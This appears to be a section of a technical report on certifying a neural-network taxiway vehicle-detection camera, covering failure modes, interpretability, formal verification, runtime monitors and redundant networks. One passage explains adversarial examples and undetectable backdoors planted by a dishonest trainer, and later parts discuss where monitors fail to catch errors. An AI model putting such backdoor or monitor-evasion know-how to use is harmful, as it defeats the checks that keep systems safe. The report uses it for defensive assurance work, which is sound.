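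score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If z is 3, the score for a vehicle is 0.95. Suppose an unusual picture, perhaps of sunlight on wet concrete, doubles the values in the last layer. Apart from a small constant, z also doubles, to 6, and the score rises to 0.998. The network becomes more confident, although its training included no pictures like this one. If z starts at −3, the same doubling lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.002, so the network becomes more confident that the taxiway is empty. Training makes the scores sensible for pictures like those in the training data but does little to constrain them for other pictures.

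Guo and colleagues tested the satellite networks by removing the building from the picture and leaving only its damaged surroundings. Depending on the network, 56–89% of the empty sites still received a damage grade. The experiment counted any damage score above 0.5, so it doesn't show how confident the networks were in these wrong grades.

D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease networks give more direct evidence about confidence. A network is well calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease, so that about 80% of those with a score of 0.8 have it. Calibration plots for two of the networks were nearly identical for each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the unfamiliar one. Calibration measured inside the operating domain is therefore a poor guide to what a score means outside it.

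Output tests can find particular errors of this kind. The abnormal-range run already includes glare, blur and frozen images, and the developers can add fog, a cracked lens or an aircraft under tow. But they can't calculate a miss rate for everything outside the domain, because the formula behind the 299 encounters requires test cases drawn in the proportions of real use, and nobody knows how often unanticipated events occur.

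A more useful test would check whether the whole camera system stays within its domain. For example, the developers could record how often the fault light comes on as fog thickens, and whether pilots switch the camera off when visibility falls below 1,000 metres. Monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs can help, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* warns that subtle changes in how a picture was taken can make a network less accurate without setting them off.

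### Crafted inputs and backdoors

Some failures appear only when the input contains a trigger, which can be there by accident. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, used seven commercial driver-assistance cameras to film a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, then ran four widely used object detectors on the recordings. In footage from a Tesla's front camera, one detector's confidence that the car was there was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them on. The effect was strongest in the dark, and the confidence rose and fell with the flashing, about 1.3 times a second.

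This is the reverse of the beacon shortcut, since here the light hides the vehicle. It could also defeat the filter that follows the taxi camera's network. At 10 frames a second, each flash cycle lasts seven or eight frames. If the network misses the vehicle in four of them, it never detects the vehicle in more than four frames in a row, so a filter that requires five will never sound the alert. The camera would miss the whole encounter even though the network was right about nearly half the frames. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not solve the problem in experiments by Feldman and colleagues.

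The researchers began the work because Teslas on autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents, but they did not have access to Tesla's detector and cannot say that flashing lights caused the crashes. An output test would show whether flashing lights affect detection by the taxi camera. The developers need to run that test with the filter in place, on continuous recordings of vehicles with various beacons at night.

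An attacker can also construct a trigger deliberately, by making small changes to a picture that are chosen to alter the output. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. To see why this works, suppose a single unit adds up a million pixel values, each multiplied by either 0.001 or −0.001, and an attacker may change each pixel by 1% of the brightness range. If every change is in the direction that raises the sum, the total shift is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the typical shift is only about 0.01. A real network is more complicated, but the same difference between chosen and random changes explains why it can be stable under ordinary sensor noise and still fail on an adversarial example.

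Adding more test encounters is unlikely to reveal failures on crafted inputs, because normal recordings almost never contain such inputs. Developers can instead run programs that search for them. Finding one proves that the weakness exists, but a program can fail to find a weakness that is there.

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody plants during training. The network behaves normally except on inputs with a secret change, for which it gives the answer the attacker wants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Output testing therefore cannot be relied on to find such a backdoor, because both models would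 get the same result on the 3,000 encounters and on any larger test the developers could feasibly run.

For some simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that nobody can feasibly detect the backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. The proof does not cover large vision networks, so inspecting those may still be useful, but an assessor should not accept a general promise that inspection would reveal any backdoor.

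A customer can defend against a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each picture before the network processes it may disrupt the secret change, but only if the customer knows roughly how large that change can be. Extra training may not remove the backdoor. For the taxi camera, the practical protection is process evidence. The developers should know who trained the network and on whose computers, where any ready-made weights came from, and whether the file in the aircraft is the one they tested.

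### Which failures matter most when the harm is minor

A missed vehicle counts as minor because the pilots normally see it themselves. How much each of the five failures matters therefore depends on how often it occurs in ordinary taxiing and whether it occurs when the pilots are also likely to miss the vehicle.

Hidden subgroups come first on both grounds. Suppose pilots overlook 1 vehicle in 1,000 overall but 1 in 20 of those with their beacons off. If the camera's misses were unrelated to the pilots', both would miss about 1 vehicle in 200,000. But the camera misses 40% of vehicles without beacons, so both miss about 1 in 5,000, or 40 times as many. That is still five times better than having no camera, as long as the pilots keep looking out as carefully as before. But most of the benefit expected from the camera's average miss rate is lost, and an assessor would learn this only from results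 for the subgroup.

Shortcuts rank second, largely because they create such subgroups. A shortcut does serious damage only where its cue is unreliable, so shortcuts matter most to a developer who sells the same camera to many airports.

Confident errors outside the operating domain rank third. They would rank higher if pilots tended to leave the camera on in fog, but fog is easy to recognise, and the developers can check that pilots respect the visibility limit.

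Underspecification ranks fourth because stress tests on the single frozen network address most of it. It matters more for a team that retrains every few months and is tempted to repeat only the standard test.

Crafted inputs and backdoors rank last for an advisory camera, although they are the hardest to rule out. An attacker would need access to the taxiway or the training process, and would only suppress a warning to pilots who are already looking out of the window. Flashing lights are an exception because they are on vehicles at every airport and could cause failures without an attacker, so the developers should test them as part of normal use. The ranking would change if another team connected the same network to the aircraft's brakes.

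## What examining the network's internals adds

Testers can check a network's outputs for a shortcut only once somebody suspects the cue it relies on. Looking inside the taxi camera's network might suggest cues nobody thought of, and might rule out some failures for a whole range of pictures rather than just a sample.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the network's score. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

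influence of pixel i = ∂(score) / ∂xᵢ

If a heat map for a picture of a fuel truck is hottest at the beacon, the developers have a reason to test whether beacons affect the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues used this method to find that the left and right markers on chest X-rays might matter, then confirmed their effect by swapping them.

Heat maps have a poor record as proof of anything more. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a check by Adebayo and colleagues, who randomised networks' weights and training labels and found that many aspects of the maps did not change. A network with random weights has learned nothing about trucks, so if its heat map of a truck looks convincing, the map probably reflects features of the picture itself, such as the truck's sharp edges.

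*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects further failures of heat maps. Minor changes to a picture can alter its map greatly, and researchers have constructed pictures that change the map arbitrarily while the network's output stays the same. An assessor could therefore see a map centred on the truck even though the network relies on the beacon. Heat maps are a good source of ideas for output tests, but they cannot show that a shortcut is absent.

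### Tests for internal concepts

The usual way to test whether a network represents a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the network's activations. To test for beacons, the developers would run the camera's network on 1,000 pictures of vehicles, half with the beacon on, and record the activations in one layer. They would train the probe on some of these activations and check whether it can tell "on" from "off" in the rest.

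Probes can do well even on networks with random weights, because a random mixture of pixel values still contains information about the picture. A successful probe therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a randomised language model and 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, although the model had learned no language. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of regions tested.

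The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the difference between the two results. If the beacon probe is right 95% of the time on the trained network and 90% on the random one, training accounts for at most 5 percentage points of its accuracy. For probes, this comparison removes some false findings and makes others much smaller.

A probe also detects what a network encodes, which may differ from what it uses. The camera's network could encode beacons without using them to score vehicles. To find out, the developers can remove the beacon signal from the activations and see whether the vehicle score falls. If it does, the network was probably using the signal. A score that doesn't fall is inconclusive, because networks often have several routes to the same answer and another can compensate for the one removed.

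A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a short list of "features", which people then try to interpret, so they don't have to name a concept in advance. However, researchers have also found features that look interpretable in randomised language models, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features often do no better than stronger conventional methods.

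### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. It is meant to replace code coverage, which a single photograph can satisfy, but full neuron coverage is nearly as easy to achieve. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a few training images can reach 100%.

Researchers have proposed four stricter measures modelled on MC/DC, an aviation software criterion that requires tests to show that each condition independently affects the result. The measure closest to MC/DC applies to a unit A in one layer and a unit D in the next. It requires two test inputs between which A and D each change from on to off or from off to on, while every other unit in A's layer keeps its state.

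The paper's own worked example shows a weakness in the definition. D receives the sum 2A − 7B + C from three units. For the first input, A is 0.4 and B and C are 0, so the sum is 0.8 and D is on. For the second, A is 0, B is 2 and C is 0, so the sum is −14 and D is off. The pair A and D counts as covered because the definition treats B as on for both inputs. But D switched off because B rose from 0 to 2. If only A had changed, the sum would have fallen to 0, which the definition does not count as switching off.

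These measures also take a lot of work to satisfy. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 units have a million pairs, and covering each pair requires two suitable pictures. Sun and colleagues judged the measures by how well they helped find adversarial examples, which are rare on a taxiway. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted ordinary faults instead, and found that selecting pictures by neuron coverage did little better than choosing them at random.

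### Formal proof

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a defined range. For the taxi camera, it might try to prove that the network still detects a particular truck when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

The verifier replaces each pixel value with a range and works out what range each unit can produce, layer by layer. Suppose a very small network has one pixel with brightness x between 0.4 and 0.6, and reports a vehicle if its score is above zero:

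A = max(0, x − 0.5), B = max(0, 0.5 − x), score = 0.15 − A − B

A and B can each be as high as 0.1, so the verifier calculates a lowest possible score of −0.05 and cannot prove the statement. This bound is too pessimistic because A and B are never positive together. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, B is 0, and if x is at most 0.5, A is 0. The score is at least 0.05 in both cases, and together they cover every value of x, so the verifier has proved the statement.

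Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits could produce about a billion. Modern verifiers avoid checking most of these cases by calculating tighter bounds and discarding whole groups at once.

An annual competition shows what sizes of network researchers now attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems with these among them:

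| Network | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Vision transformers for small photos | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for small photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The table lists what the tools had to attempt, whether or not they proved it. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel vary, and the vision transformers are hard because of their structure even though they are much smaller. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make proofs feasible, and they classify only about 60% of normal photos correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on this year's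 competition in Lisbon, which again compared the tools' speed and the network sizes they could handle.

A taxi-camera network with a million weights is therefore within the range of sizes that researchers attempt. Its input size is more of a problem, because a 640-by-360-pixel colour picture has about 690,000 values, over four times as many as VGG-16 receives.

Even a successful proof covers only slight variations of one recorded picture. If the network misses a dark tug in that picture, a verifier may prove that it also misses the tug in every slight variation. A pixel change of 1/255 is far smaller than the change from dry to wet concrete. Such proofs can support EASA's stability objective for the pictures tested, but they don't measure the miss rate.

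It would be more useful for the developers to try to prove something narrower, that the network still detects the truck when the few pixels showing the beacon take any value and the rest stay fixed. Such a proof would show that detection in that picture doesn't depend on those pixels, and it should be easier than a proof that lets every pixel vary. It would not be enough at night, because a beacon also lights up the ground around it.

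Another approach comes closer to covering the operating domain. In one of the competition's problems, researchers joined a network that steers a taxiing aircraft to a second network that generates the camera images it takes as input. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but not scenes it never learned to produce, such as one with a dark tug.

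A similar problem uses generated pictures of a vehicle ahead, and these pictures are at most 64 pixels wide. If the developers shrank the taxi camera's pictures to that width, a truck at 200 metres would be less than one pixel wide.

An assessor would also need a reason to trust the verifier. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one set of problems exists only to catch tools that give false proofs.

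### Can people understand individual neurons?

Many researchers turned to probes and autoencoders because single neurons seemed unintelligible. For example, one neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He helped find the original example and now considers it a misreading. He and his colleagues had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of that early network, InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the design, without more neurons or different training data, he finds 99–100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job,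 counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Separate work at Anthropic supports this conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output, as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the Gospel writer. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

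A whole network can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are understandable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An analyst therefore has more neurons to explain for each decision in a larger model.

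Cammarata's results are the most relevant to the taxi camera because they come from image networks, while the other studies used language models. They suggest that the developers could choose a design whose neurons are easier to interpret. A neuron that responds to flashing amber lights would then be a clear hint of the beacon shortcut. But the network could still miss trucks without beacons, even if the developers fully understood that neuron.

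Examining a network's internals may also help developers check ready-made weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared language models neuron by neuron before and after extra training, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. If the method also works for vision networks, the developers could use it to see what changed between two versions of the camera's network.

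Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, and says the team now concentrates on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. A developer should not plan a certification case that depends on a complete explanation arriving soon.

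### What would count as certification evidence

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project of EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, considers where explanation methods could fill gaps in learning assurance. Failure analysis is one natural use. The paper's development process already requires developers to study the failures in the test results and pass them to the safety assessment, and an internal method could help explain why the camera missed a particular truck.

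To count as evidence in its own right, an internal method would have to support a specific claim, such as "the network does not need a beacon to detect a vehicle". The analyst should state the claim before starting the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers declare the question, report the remaining error and uncertainty, and compare the result with one from a network that lacks the mechanism.

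The developers also need to measure the method's error rate, which they can do by planting faults. They could train 59 networks on pictures in which every vehicle has its beacon on, confirm with output tests that all 59 depend on beacons, mix them with 59 sound networks, and give the full set to an analyst. If the analyst identifies all 59 faulty networks, the developers can be 95% confident that the method finds at least 95% of such faults. They can estimate its false-alarm rate from how many sound networks the analyst wrongly flags.

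With those figures, an assessor can work out what a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the camera's network has the shortcut, and that the method detects it 9 times in 10 and raises a false alarm 1 time in 10. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 3%:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.03

If the method gives a clean result equally often for faulty and sound networks, the chance stays at 20%, even if the pictures are persuasive. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so the real value is probably somewhat lower.

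If somebody can name the fault, filming a few dozen vehicles with their beacons off is a simpler way to test for it than examining the network's internals. Examining the internals is worth the effort if the method can find many kinds of fault, including ones the analyst was not told to look for, and if a company can reuse it on later products.

### The argument that black-box audits are not enough

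Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a system's outputs. They mainly discuss outside auditors of large commercial models, who could usually only send inputs and read the replies. The taxi camera's developers already have the weights, so they only have to decide whether examining them is worth the effort. The camera's assessor, however, may have no more access than those auditors did.

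Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to choose inputs by rules of thumb and will miss failures that typical test sets don't trigger. They add that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box "without additional assumptions". The taxi camera's 299-encounter test makes two such assumptions, that the encounters are independent and that they match the operational profile. These are much easier to defend for a frozen network with one task and a stated operating domain than for a chatbot that people can ask anything. The argument therefore does little to undermine a claim about the average miss rate, but it still applies in full to a claim that no picture will trigger a backdoor.

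The next premise is that test results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and that a developer who knows the tests can improve the network's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Both points apply fully to the camera, but good sampling records and an unopened second test set address most of the problem, and neither requires examining the weights.

Casper and colleagues also object that outside auditors cannot separately test parts of a system, such as an output filter. The camera's developers can run the network with and without its five-frame filter and give the assessor both results.

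The case for examining internals also rests on explanation and repair. Explanations based only on outputs are often misleading, which matters to people who may have a legal right to know why a computer refused them something. This concern hardly applies to a vehicle warning, and internal explanations such as heat maps can mislead too. The argument about repair is stronger. Developers who know only that the camera missed a truck can do little except add similar pictures and retrain, which may leave the cause in place. Knowing the cause helps them improve the network, although the retrained network still has to pass the same output tests.

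Access to the weights also allows more powerful attacks. One calculation through the network gives the direction in which to change every pixel value, whereas estimating these directions from outputs, one value at a time, would take about 690,000 runs for a 640-by-360 picture. The same is true of the camera network, and its developers can easily run such attacks, but crafted inputs are a low priority for an advisory system at Level D. Auditors with access to a language model's weights can also retrain it slightly to see whether dangerous knowledge resurfaces, but this test does not apply to a network that only scores pictures for vehicles, because it has no comparable hidden abilities.

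Casper and colleagues argue that internal evidence can show that something is absent. Their example is a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a probe cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics. For the camera, the same reasoning would require that no probe can detect from the network's activations whether a beacon is on. A probe probably could, even in a good network, because a flashing light is a conspicuous part of the picture. A probe might also fail only because it is too simple.

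The last part of their case concerns what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. This argument applies fully to the camera and supports the use of process evidence.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output testing as the minimum for any informative audit, because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An analyst can misread a network's weights, but a truck missed during a test is clearly a failure. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues. For a small, frozen perception network at Level D, they give good reasons to demand data records but only modest reasons to demand internal analysis.

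### Which evidence finds each failure most cheaply

| Failure | Output evidence | Internal evidence | Process evidence | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Confirms a suspected cue when only that cue changes | May suggest a cue that nobody suspected | Shows which cues accompany vehicles in the training data | Process to find it, output to confirm it |
| Hidden subgroup | Shows a pattern in the misses, if there are enough of them | May group similar pictures together | Shows which vehicles are rare in the data | Output; process if the test has few misses |
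| Underspecification | Shows where several trained networks disagree | Describes one network at a time | Shows which conditions have few training pictures | Output |
| Confident errors outside the domain | Shows the response to fog, glare or a frozen image | May show that activations are unusual | Shows what the training data left out | Output |
| Crafted inputs and backdoors | Rarely includes the trigger | Finds crafted inputs quickly; may miss backdoors | Shows who trained the network and supplied the weights | Internal for crafted inputs, process for backdoors |

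The last column gives a judgement for a Level D camera whose developers have their own data and test recordings. Internal evidence comes first only for crafted inputs. A company that buys a finished network without its training data would have to rely more on the internal column, because much of the process column would be empty.

### Where auditing the training data works best

Engineers can spot a potential shortcut in the training data before anyone trains a network. Suppose the training set has 10,000 pictures with a vehicle and 10,000 without. An engineer looks at a random 300 of the vehicle pictures and sees a lit amber beacon in 297, then looks at a random 300 of the empty taxiways and sees no amber lights. At ten seconds a picture, this takes about an hour and 40 minutes. If the whole set is similar, the rule "amber light means vehicle" is right for 99.5% of the pictures, so a network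 that learns only this rule leaves little error for training to correct. The engineer can find the pattern by noticing what the pictures have in common, without suspecting beacons beforehand.

An output test on recordings from the same airports would miss this. An internal analysis might find the amber detector, but it would take longer and could raise a false alarm.

Data records are even more useful when the test set is at fault. If the same truck appears in both the training and test data, the camera's score does not reveal it. Examining the weights helps little, because a network that has memorised a truck may look much like one that has learned to recognise trucks. Comparing the dates, airports and vehicle identities in the two sets reveals the overlap in minutes. Checking the labels against the vehicles' position records also reveals any dark tugs that the labellers missed in both sets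 and the network has learned to ignore.

Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training sets that found hateful and abusive material earlier users had overlooked. They add that access to the data helps investigate poisoning, in which an attacker plants pictures to create a backdoor. Such access does not help against a dishonest trainer who alters the weights directly, as in the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

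A data audit can show which cues a network could have learned, but not whether it learned them. The camera's network may have learned the shape of trucks despite the beacons, perhaps because it started from weights trained on millions of other photographs. The developers should therefore test the network's outputs for each suspicious cue in the data, for example by filming some trucks with their beacons off.

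## Adding monitors and a second network

Testing and data audits won't remove every fault from the taxi camera's network, but designers can limit the harm from the remaining faults without explaining how the network works. They can add a monitor, a separate function that checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and can suppress them. Alternatively, they can add a second network that does the same job as the first. Either addition can fail, so the developers need evidence for it too.

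### What monitors can check

The monitors in this table are invented examples for the taxi camera.

| Monitor | When it turns on the fault light | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain check | Speed is above 30 knots or reported visibility is below 1,000 metres | A fog bank missing from the weather report |
| Unfamiliar-picture check | Brightness or contrast is unlike that of the training pictures | A dark tug in an ordinary picture |
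| Confidence threshold | The vehicle score is between 0.2 and 0.5, just too low for a warning | A tug with a score of 0.02 |
| Plausibility check | A detected vehicle vanishes from the middle of the view | A vehicle the network never detected |

The operating-domain check is the easiest to justify because it applies simple rules to ordinary sensors, so engineers can trace and verify it like any other software. But it needs a sensor for every condition it checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* added monitors to a runway detector, and its domain check used only the aircraft's position and attitude because the images had no weather records. Adding artificial fog to the images did not change those data, so the check could not detect the fog.

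They therefore also measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges, and rejected it if any value was extreme compared with the training data. If each measure rejects 1% of normal pictures, the four together reject up to 4%. For the taxi camera, that is up to 480 frames per flight, or 48 seconds of taxiing.

Cima and colleagues suggest measuring parts of a picture separately, since the picture's overall brightness can be normal while a truck stands in deep shadow. They also point out that software can brighten a dark picture into the accepted range, but the brightened picture may still contain less information than one taken in good light.

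A confidence threshold requires well-calibrated scores. Modern networks often lack these, according to Cima and colleagues, although developers can improve calibration by rescaling the scores using separate data. But if a dark tug and an empty taxiway both score 0.02, their scores will still be equal after rescaling, so no threshold can separate them.

A plausibility check could catch some misses caused by flashing lights. If a vehicle disappeared from the network's detections with each flash, the check would turn on the fault light, even if the five-frame filter never sounded the alert.

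### Misses caught and warnings lost

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how much monitors help a detector that misses people. They ran YOLOv8 on 2,693 everyday photographs and added monitors that reject photographs in which the detector seems likely to miss someone. They set each monitor to reject about 5% of the everyday photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the photographs each monitor accepted.

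| Monitor | Everyday photos | Bad weather | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| Three detectors of unfamiliar pictures | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% | 26.0–34.1% |
| Trained failure predictor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% |

The monitors that flag unfamiliar pictures barely helped on everyday photos, because the detector can miss a person even in a picture that looks familiar. Their AUC for identifying pictures with a missed person was 0.53 to 0.54, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.93 for the failure predictor.

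The failure predictor did better because it had learned from tens of thousands of pictures labelled to show whether the detector had missed somebody. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network. The taxi camera's developers would therefore have to add another opaque network, with its own data, tests and computing needs. The predictor's advantage also shrank to about 5 percentage points in bad weather, when pilots would need it most.

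These percentages exclude people in rejected pictures, so a monitor could score well by rejecting nearly every difficult scene. An assessor should ask how many pictures it rejects in total. Published scores for detectors of unfamiliar objects can also hide failures. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the standard benchmark does not penalise a system for ignoring an unknown object, so the taxi camera could completely miss a new type of baggage loader without lowering its score.

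Even a good monitor can block many correct warnings, because misses are rare. Suppose the camera misses 100 of 10,000 encounters, and a monitor catches 60 of those misses but also rejects 5% of the encounters the camera got right. If the monitor suppresses the camera's output when it rejects an encounter, the pilots lose 495 correct warnings, about eight for every miss caught. A monitor that rejected 5% of encounters at random would catch 5 misses and block 99 correct warnings for each.

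The taxi camera should therefore keep giving warnings when the monitor rejects a frame, and use the monitor only to turn on the fault light, so that no warnings are lost. But if the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of frames, the light is on for about a minute of a 20-minute taxi. Pilots could tolerate the light for one continuous minute, but they would soon ignore it if it flickered throughout the taxi.

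### EASA's risk-mitigation objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper accepts that developers cannot always explain a network fully, and sets two objectives for the remaining risk. Under SRM-01, applicants should plan the rest of their work, then decide whether they have covered the objectives for explanation and learning assurance well enough or need an extra layer of protection. They are more likely to need one if the system has more authority or the network's function is more critical. Experience in service also affects the decision.

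Under SRM-02, applicants should provide that layer if they need it. It could be a monitor that shuts off the network's output and hands over to a conventional backup. Where appropriate, it could be a switch for turning the function off when wrong outputs distract users. For an advisory camera at Level D, a switch and a fault light may be enough.

EASA does not let applicants use this layer to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. The Level D classification depends on the simulator trial of the pilots' lookout, so the camera's developers could not skip that trial by adding a monitor.

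The monitor may also have to be independent of the network. A failure predictor trained on the same pictures as the network would be hard to defend as independent, because if those pictures contain no dark tugs, neither has learned about them.

### The EASA and Daedalean safety assessment

In their report for EASA and Daedalean, Cima and colleagues discuss a more ambitious use of monitors, described in ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft. A well-verified monitor supervises a complex function and switches to a simple backup if the function misbehaves. In theory, the complex function then needs much less evidence of its own. EASA does not recognise the standard as an accepted way to show compliance.

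The backup may be the hardest part to design. An automatic taxi system can usually stop safely on a taxiway, but stopping on an active runway may be more dangerous than continuing. The monitor can be just as hard to design. To detect that the taxi camera has missed a truck, a monitor must itself detect the truck. Cima and colleagues argue that developers would probably get a more reliable system by putting that effort into the original function. The switch between the original function and the backup can also introduce new failures.

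Even a perfect monitor would not make the network useful. If the fault light stayed on for the whole taxi, the camera would have no unannounced misses, but the pilots could not rely on its help. Cima and colleagues conclude that a monitor cannot generally replace assurance of the network, and they would not lower the network's assurance level on the grounds that a monitor supervises it.

A monitor is more convincing when it measures the same thing as the network in a different way. Cima and colleagues describe an automatic taxi system in which a neural network follows the centre line and a monitor using satellite and inertial navigation can stop the aircraft if it strays too far. A monitor could similarly compare the taxi camera's detections with the positions that some airport vehicles broadcast by radio. A dark tug that broadcasts its position is as easy to locate at night as by day, but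 this check doesn't cover vehicles without a transmitter.

A hazard assessment of a Daedalean system that warns pilots about other aircraft in flight shows how important it is to tell the crew about a failure.

| Failure of the traffic-warning system | Class |
|---|---|
| It stops working and alerts the crew | Minor |
| It stops working without alerting the crew, and no aircraft poses a threat | Major |
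| It stops working without alerting the crew, and another aircraft poses a threat | Hazardous |
| It stays on below 300 feet, where it should be off | Major |

The second row also covers a system that is wrongly switched off above 300 feet, so a monitor that silently suppresses correct warnings could turn a minor failure into a major one. The consequences are milder on a taxiway, but the taxi camera's monitor should still turn on the fault light whenever it suppresses anything. The classifications for unannounced failures are based on the assumption that pilots stay as alert as they would be without the system. That assumption is unproven, and it also supports Level D for the camera.

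### A Level C sign classifier with two networks

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues used a second network to raise their airport-sign detector from Level D to Level C. Besides informing the pilots, the new version could alert them or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission.

They tried to make the two networks as different as possible.

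| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Main image-processing part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training pictures | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks and kept the data in separate repositories. The requirements also call for different hardware and different testers. The team linked each picture to the data requirements it meets, so reviewers could look for conditions with too few pictures.

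A conventional program compares the two networks' outputs. It passes on the first network's result only if both report the same type of sign in roughly the same place, and otherwise marks the output as invalid. To compare places, it divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.32. This threshold is lenient enough to accept two boxes of equal size when one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives 0.33.

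Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time on their test pictures. The second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test set. But the safety argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, and they give no figure for this.

They then checked 23 objectives that Level C adds to or changes from Level D. They met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the network instead of the finished program. They justified the other 5 by pointing to the two networks and the comparison program. These include traceability and test coverage of the low-level requirements, objectives that a single network cannot satisfy.

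Despite their different designs, the two networks also share one list of requirements for their two sets of pictures. The list covers three airports and includes fair weather, rain, snow and fog, in the morning, in the afternoon, at dawn and at dusk. It doesn't include night, so both networks could have the same weakness after dark.

### How often two networks fail together

If two networks each miss 1 vehicle in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same vehicle 1 time in 10,000. In general, for two networks with the same miss rate p:

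chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two networks' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the networks always miss the same vehicles.

| Correlation | Both networks miss | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 | 50 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 920 | 9 times |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 325 | 3 times |
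| 0.6 | about 1 in 165 | 1.7 times |

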